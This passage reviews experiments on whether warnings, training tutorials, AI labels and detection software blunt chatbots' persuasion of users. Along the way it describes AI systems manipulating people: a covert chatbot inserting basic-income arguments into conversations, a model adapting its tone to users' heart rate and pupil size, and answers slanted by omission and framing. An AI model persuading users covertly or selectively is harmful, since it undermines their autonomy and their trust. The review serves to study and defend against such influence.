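Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut opinion change by 48%. This may be too high. When they combined the results in points, the warnings removed 2.06 points from an average change of 8.42, which suggests a cut of about a quarter. The two averages may weight the experiments differently, so a quarter isn't a proper estimate either. One reason to be wary of the 48% is that it averages 32 separate percentages, 30 of which compare groups of only about 27 people discussing a single issue. If the unwarned people in one of these comparisons happen to change their opinions a lot, the warning looks more effective on that issue, and the percentage also looks more precise, so it counts for more in the average.

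Another problem works in the opposite direction. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the model argued against nearly everyone's first answer. Some of the 8.42-point shift would therefore have happened without persuasion, and no warning could have prevented that part. The evidence seems to support a cut of between a quarter and a half.

Warned people may also have been reluctant to admit that the chatbot had swayed them. The first experiment included a choice of which charity should receive $100, which is stronger evidence than a stated opinion, but the main result averages that choice with four opinion questions. Orchinik and Rand report no measure of noticing, so we can't tell whether warned people spotted more one-sided arguments or gave less weight to all of them.

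### A chatbot from the other party

DiGiuseppe and Robison, in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, used a more hostile warning. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. GPT-4.1, which was told to be persuasive but truthful, then argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

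Before the chat, a control group saw a blank waiting screen. The others saw one of three messages:

- **Even-handed caution.** ChatGPT learned from diverse sources, its makers try to reduce bias, and no system is perfectly neutral. People should treat its replies as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth on complex or contested issues".
- **Opposing bias.** Republicans read that the training data included a lot of "left-leaning material from mainstream media, academic sources, and progressive websites". Democrats read the equivalent about "right-leaning material" from cable news, X and conservative websites. Both groups read that this could bias the replies against their side.
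- **Opposing bias and an opposing boss.** This added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 towards Joe Biden's re-election, and saw Altman pictured with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about a $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw Altman pictured with Trump.

| Message | Fall in agreement with the rejected belief (0–4 scale) | Cut in persuasion (95% interval) |
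|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Even-handed caution | About 1.17 | About 2% (could be chance) |
| Opposing bias | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Opposing bias and boss | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

These percentages may be slightly low because some of the control group's 1.20-point change might have occurred without a chat. If 0.2 points would have, the strongest message cut the remaining persuasion by 34%.

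Unlike Orchinik and Rand, DiGiuseppe and Robison checked what people had noticed by asking them after the chat whether ChatGPT had a left-wing bias, a right-wing bias or neither. Both hostile messages made Democrats and Republicans more likely to say ChatGPT was biased against their own party. Between 76% and 80% of participants correctly recalled which bias the researchers had mentioned, if any. The researchers didn't ask people how far their own views had moved.

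DiGiuseppe and Robison decided at random which people to make suspicious, and suspicion reduced persuasion. The research on budget chatbots needed the same random assignment, because the 54% of users who called a slanted chatbot biased had become suspicious on their own.

However, the suspicion had little to do with what the chatbot wrote. Democrats and Republicans received opposite warnings about the same model, which had the same instructions for both groups. People may have thought they noticed a bias mainly because they had just read about one.

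### Why did the warning about writing fail?

The warning about biased writing suggestions made no detectable difference, but a reduction of about a quarter in the suggestions' effect could have gone undetected in that experiment. If warnings typically remove about that much, all three results could be consistent. The shopping experiment's result would fit too, since its warning and labels may have removed about 14%.

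If the difference is real, the source of the threat could explain it. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested this directly. The hostile messages reduced persuasion, while the even-handed one had no clear effect, though it could still have reduced persuasion by up to about 17%. But a hostile political party can't be essential, since Orchinik and Rand's general lesson worked without mentioning one. Both their lesson and the hostile messages gave people a reason to expect one-sided arguments. The even-handed message mostly reassured people. Readers could take it, and perhaps the writing warning too, as advice to check facts, which is little help against a true but selective argument.

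This explanation fits persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people respond differently to a message once they see a motive behind it. An easy test would be to add only the sentence about motives to an otherwise reassuring message.

Knowing the direction of the slant seems to matter less. People who learned which side Grok would argue for resisted it about as much as those who had only the general lesson, although the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Knowing the direction may matter more for writing suggestions, because a writer may need to see several before spotting a pattern, while someone debating a chatbot can see its position after one reply.

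An open argument also stays separate from people's own words, while writers may come to see a suggestion as their own idea. None of these experiments tested this explanation, because none gave the same warning to both people who chatted and people who wrote. A study could randomly assign people to chat or write about the death penalty, with or without Orchinik and Rand's lesson, and see whether the lesson helps only those who chat.

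The successful warnings came before the task, as the writing warning did, so their timing can't explain much. A warning during the task might work better, as Williams-Ceci suspects, but it could also interrupt the work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which describes a tool for spotting manipulation in AI conversations, cites brain-imaging evidence that people tend to disregard warnings that interrupt what they are doing. They disregarded the same warning much less when it came at a quieter moment. For a writer, that moment might be the end of a paragraph.

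Help can also work after a model has influenced people. When Costello and colleagues had a model correct its earlier false claims about a conspiracy theory, the correction more than reversed their effect. The debriefing after the writing task did not reverse the assistant's effect. The correction addressed particular claims, which may be easier to act on than being told that an assistant was biased.

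### Better judgement or less trust

A warning can reduce persuasion by helping people recognise slanted answers or by making them trust every answer less. Suppose that 100 people read a slanted answer, another 100 read a fair one, and we count how many in each group accept it. These figures are invented:

| | Accept the fair answer | Accept the slanted answer | d′ (ability to tell them apart) |
|---|---|---|---|
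| No warning | 70 | 60 | 0.27 |
| Warning that causes general distrust | 50 | 40 | 0.25 |
| Warning that improves judgement | 70 | 40 | 0.78 |

Both warnings lower acceptance of the slanted answer from 60 to 40 percent, so the two would look equally effective in an experiment that used only slanted answers. In ordinary use, their results would be very different. If one answer in ten is slanted, the warning that causes distrust would lead people to reject 20 more slanted answers and 180 more fair ones out of every 1,000.

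Neither of the main experiments included a fair, balanced answer for comparison. DiGiuseppe and Robison's comes closest to measuring the harm a warning can do, because its chatbot was truthful. Without a warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned a belief that economists reject. With the strongest warning, 22.1% did, so about 12 fewer people in every 100 gave up what was probably a mistake. The size of the harm depends on how far one trusts the economists' consensus, and the researchers let the model decide what that consensus was. But the experiment shows that a warning can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

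The same warning also lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and people's willingness to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions by 0.20 SD. Orchinik and Rand found a smaller drop in trust, of 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. This small drop is encouraging, but people who say they trust AI as much as before might still discount a balanced answer that comes right after a warning. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future work.

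People may not be very good at this kind of judgement to begin with. In a study by Costello and colleagues, participants whose model promoted a conspiracy theory reported greater trust in AI than those whose model argued against one.

Teaching people to recognise manipulation doesn't necessarily help them judge what is true. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies of "inoculation", with 7,286 people in total, which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulative tactics so that they learn to resist them. Afterwards, people were better at identifying emotional manipulation but no better at telling true content from false, unless they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Someone who rejects everything emotional will reject some true stories and may still believe false ones that are told drily. Most of that evidence comes from static media, and the effects may differ in conversations.

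### Playing the part of a model

A longer lesson might do more than a warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 people in the US either watched a video on the history of AI or completed a tutorial in which they played a language model in training. The tutorial group predicted the next word, imitated example answers and picked which of two replies a rating system would score higher. They also wrote persuasive messages about losing weight and saw how models use emotional appeals and personal details.

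Each person then talked to one of three chatbots. The first asked for a donation to Save the Children, the second tried to get money for no particular cause, and the third recommended hotels, prioritizing some it marked as "Featured". The tutorial cut the chatbot's odds of success by 42%. For example, if half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1% to 66%.

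All three chatbots succeeded less often with the tutorial group, including the one raising money for a real charity. Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgement in the amounts that people paid. Among those who gave anything, the tutorial group gave more to the charity ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). However, each group started with only about 46 people, and the averages leave out everyone who refused. The evidence would be clearer if the tutorial had reduced payments to the chatbot with no cause without reducing donations to the charity.

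General distrust probably doesn't explain the effect of the tutorial. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the video and the tutorial, and the tutorial group gave the hotel chatbot higher ratings for ethics than the video group did.

### When only the rating changes

People can think less of a persuader after a disclosure and still change their minds. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 participants each hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. Participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In two of the conversations, the model received these measurements and instructions to adapt its tone to them. The researchers told participants about this halfway through.

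Before the disclosure, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had access to the measurements. Its average persuasiveness rating, with both conditions combined, then dropped from 3.24 in the second conversation to 1.96 in the third. But people's attitudes moved towards the chatbot's side about as much after the disclosure as before.

The disclosure always came in the middle, so the drop in ratings could partly reflect boredom, fatigue or a change of topic. The drop was sudden, which fits the disclosure better than a gradual loss of interest but doesn't prove the disclosure caused it. With 24 people, the study could also have missed a real reduction in attitude change. People may also find this kind of information hard to use. One participant knew about the sensing but said that "during the chat, I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

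Labels that identify a text as AI-generated have a similar weakness, because they don't give readers a motive to suspect. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested policy messages on 1,601 Americans. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most people believed the label, according to *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026).

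Telling people that an argument came from an AI may make some of them more receptive to it. Stanford (2025) reports research in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the arguments came from an AI, because they saw the AI as more objective.

### Why people argue less with a machine

People may also be open to an AI's arguments because they see no point in answering back. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Everyone talked to a language model that argued for the opposite of their view, but the researchers told some people it was an AI and others it was another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used words such as "but" and "however" less often, and changed their minds more.

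In pilot studies, people rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many described its position as fixed. Tomaino argues that this makes debating an AI seem like wasted effort. Debating normally strengthens people's own view because they have to think of reasons for it, so those who don't debate are easier to persuade.

Tomaino and Jung tested this by changing how much sense it made to argue. The AI's advantage over a supposed human shrank when they told people that the AI could be persuaded, when they gave people the goal of persuading it, and when people read a message they couldn't answer. Tomaino's summary doesn't give the size of these effects, but together they are better evidence for the explanation than a correlation between arguing and resistance would be.

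The result for one-way messages may explain why an AI label made no difference to Gallegos and colleagues' readers, who had nobody to argue with. Tomaino's study is harder to reconcile with another, whose researchers write in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that people changed their beliefs more when they thought a human expert was talking to them, but not when they thought it was ChatGPT. People may argue less with an expert than with another participant, which would make an expert harder for AI to match.

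DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts support the same conclusion as Tomaino's experiments. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of conversations and judge which person was more argumentative and which was more dismissive. People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, but they weren't clearly more dismissive. This is a little reassuring, since people who engage with an argument at least have a chance to learn that it is sound.

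Encouraging users to argue back could be an easy way to protect them, but it has the same drawback as a warning, because people who argue mostly defend what they already believe, whether or not it is true. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the people who argued were defending beliefs that most economists reject. Asking a chatbot for the best case against its own answer might be a better habit, because it raises new considerations without using the user's first opinion as the standard for judging the answer.

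### Software that labels persuasion

Software could check answers for slant so that users don't have to. Some programs are trained on passages that people have labelled. Others prompt a general language model with a list of frames or techniques, with definitions, to identify which ones a passage contains. The program then highlights the passage or adds a note. In the second answer about the 20-mile speed limit, it might label the frame as economic and highlight the claim that drivers "lose" a minute.

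Such tools catch open persuasion better than the subtle kind. In a review of earlier work, Fan and colleagues write that overt persuasion by AI is relatively easy to identify, but subtle cues are still difficult to spot. Human labels also limit accuracy. Coders often disagree about which words carry a frame, so a tool trained on their labels has no clear standard to meet.

A fairly accurate tool can also raise mostly false alarms. In the eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, or 34 in every 1,000. A detector that was right 90% of the time, whether or not a conversation contained a covert argument, would catch about 31 of those 34 and wrongly flag about 97 of the other 966. About three-quarters of its alerts would be wrong, and users would soon learn to ignore them or to distrust ordinary answers.

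Omissions are harder to detect because software can highlight only what is in the answer. The second speed-limit answer leaves out the fact that serious injuries halved, and labeling its wording would not reveal that. To find what is missing, a tool needs another source to compare the answer with.

Showing two opposed answers side by side would give readers a comparison, which could help them notice the framing. Classic framing research offers some indirect support. When Tversky and Kahneman showed people the combined results of two gambles, everyone chose the better pair, and Chong and Druckman found that competition between political frames changes their influence. The gambling result may not carry over to most political questions, though, because they don't have a correct answer.

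A trial of these tools should include fair answers as well as slanted ones. Researchers could show people an answer alone, with highlights, or beside an opposing answer, and check whether acceptance falls only when the original is slanted. Fair answers are especially important for testing the side-by-side display, because placing a weak opposing case next to an accurate answer could make the two look equally credible.
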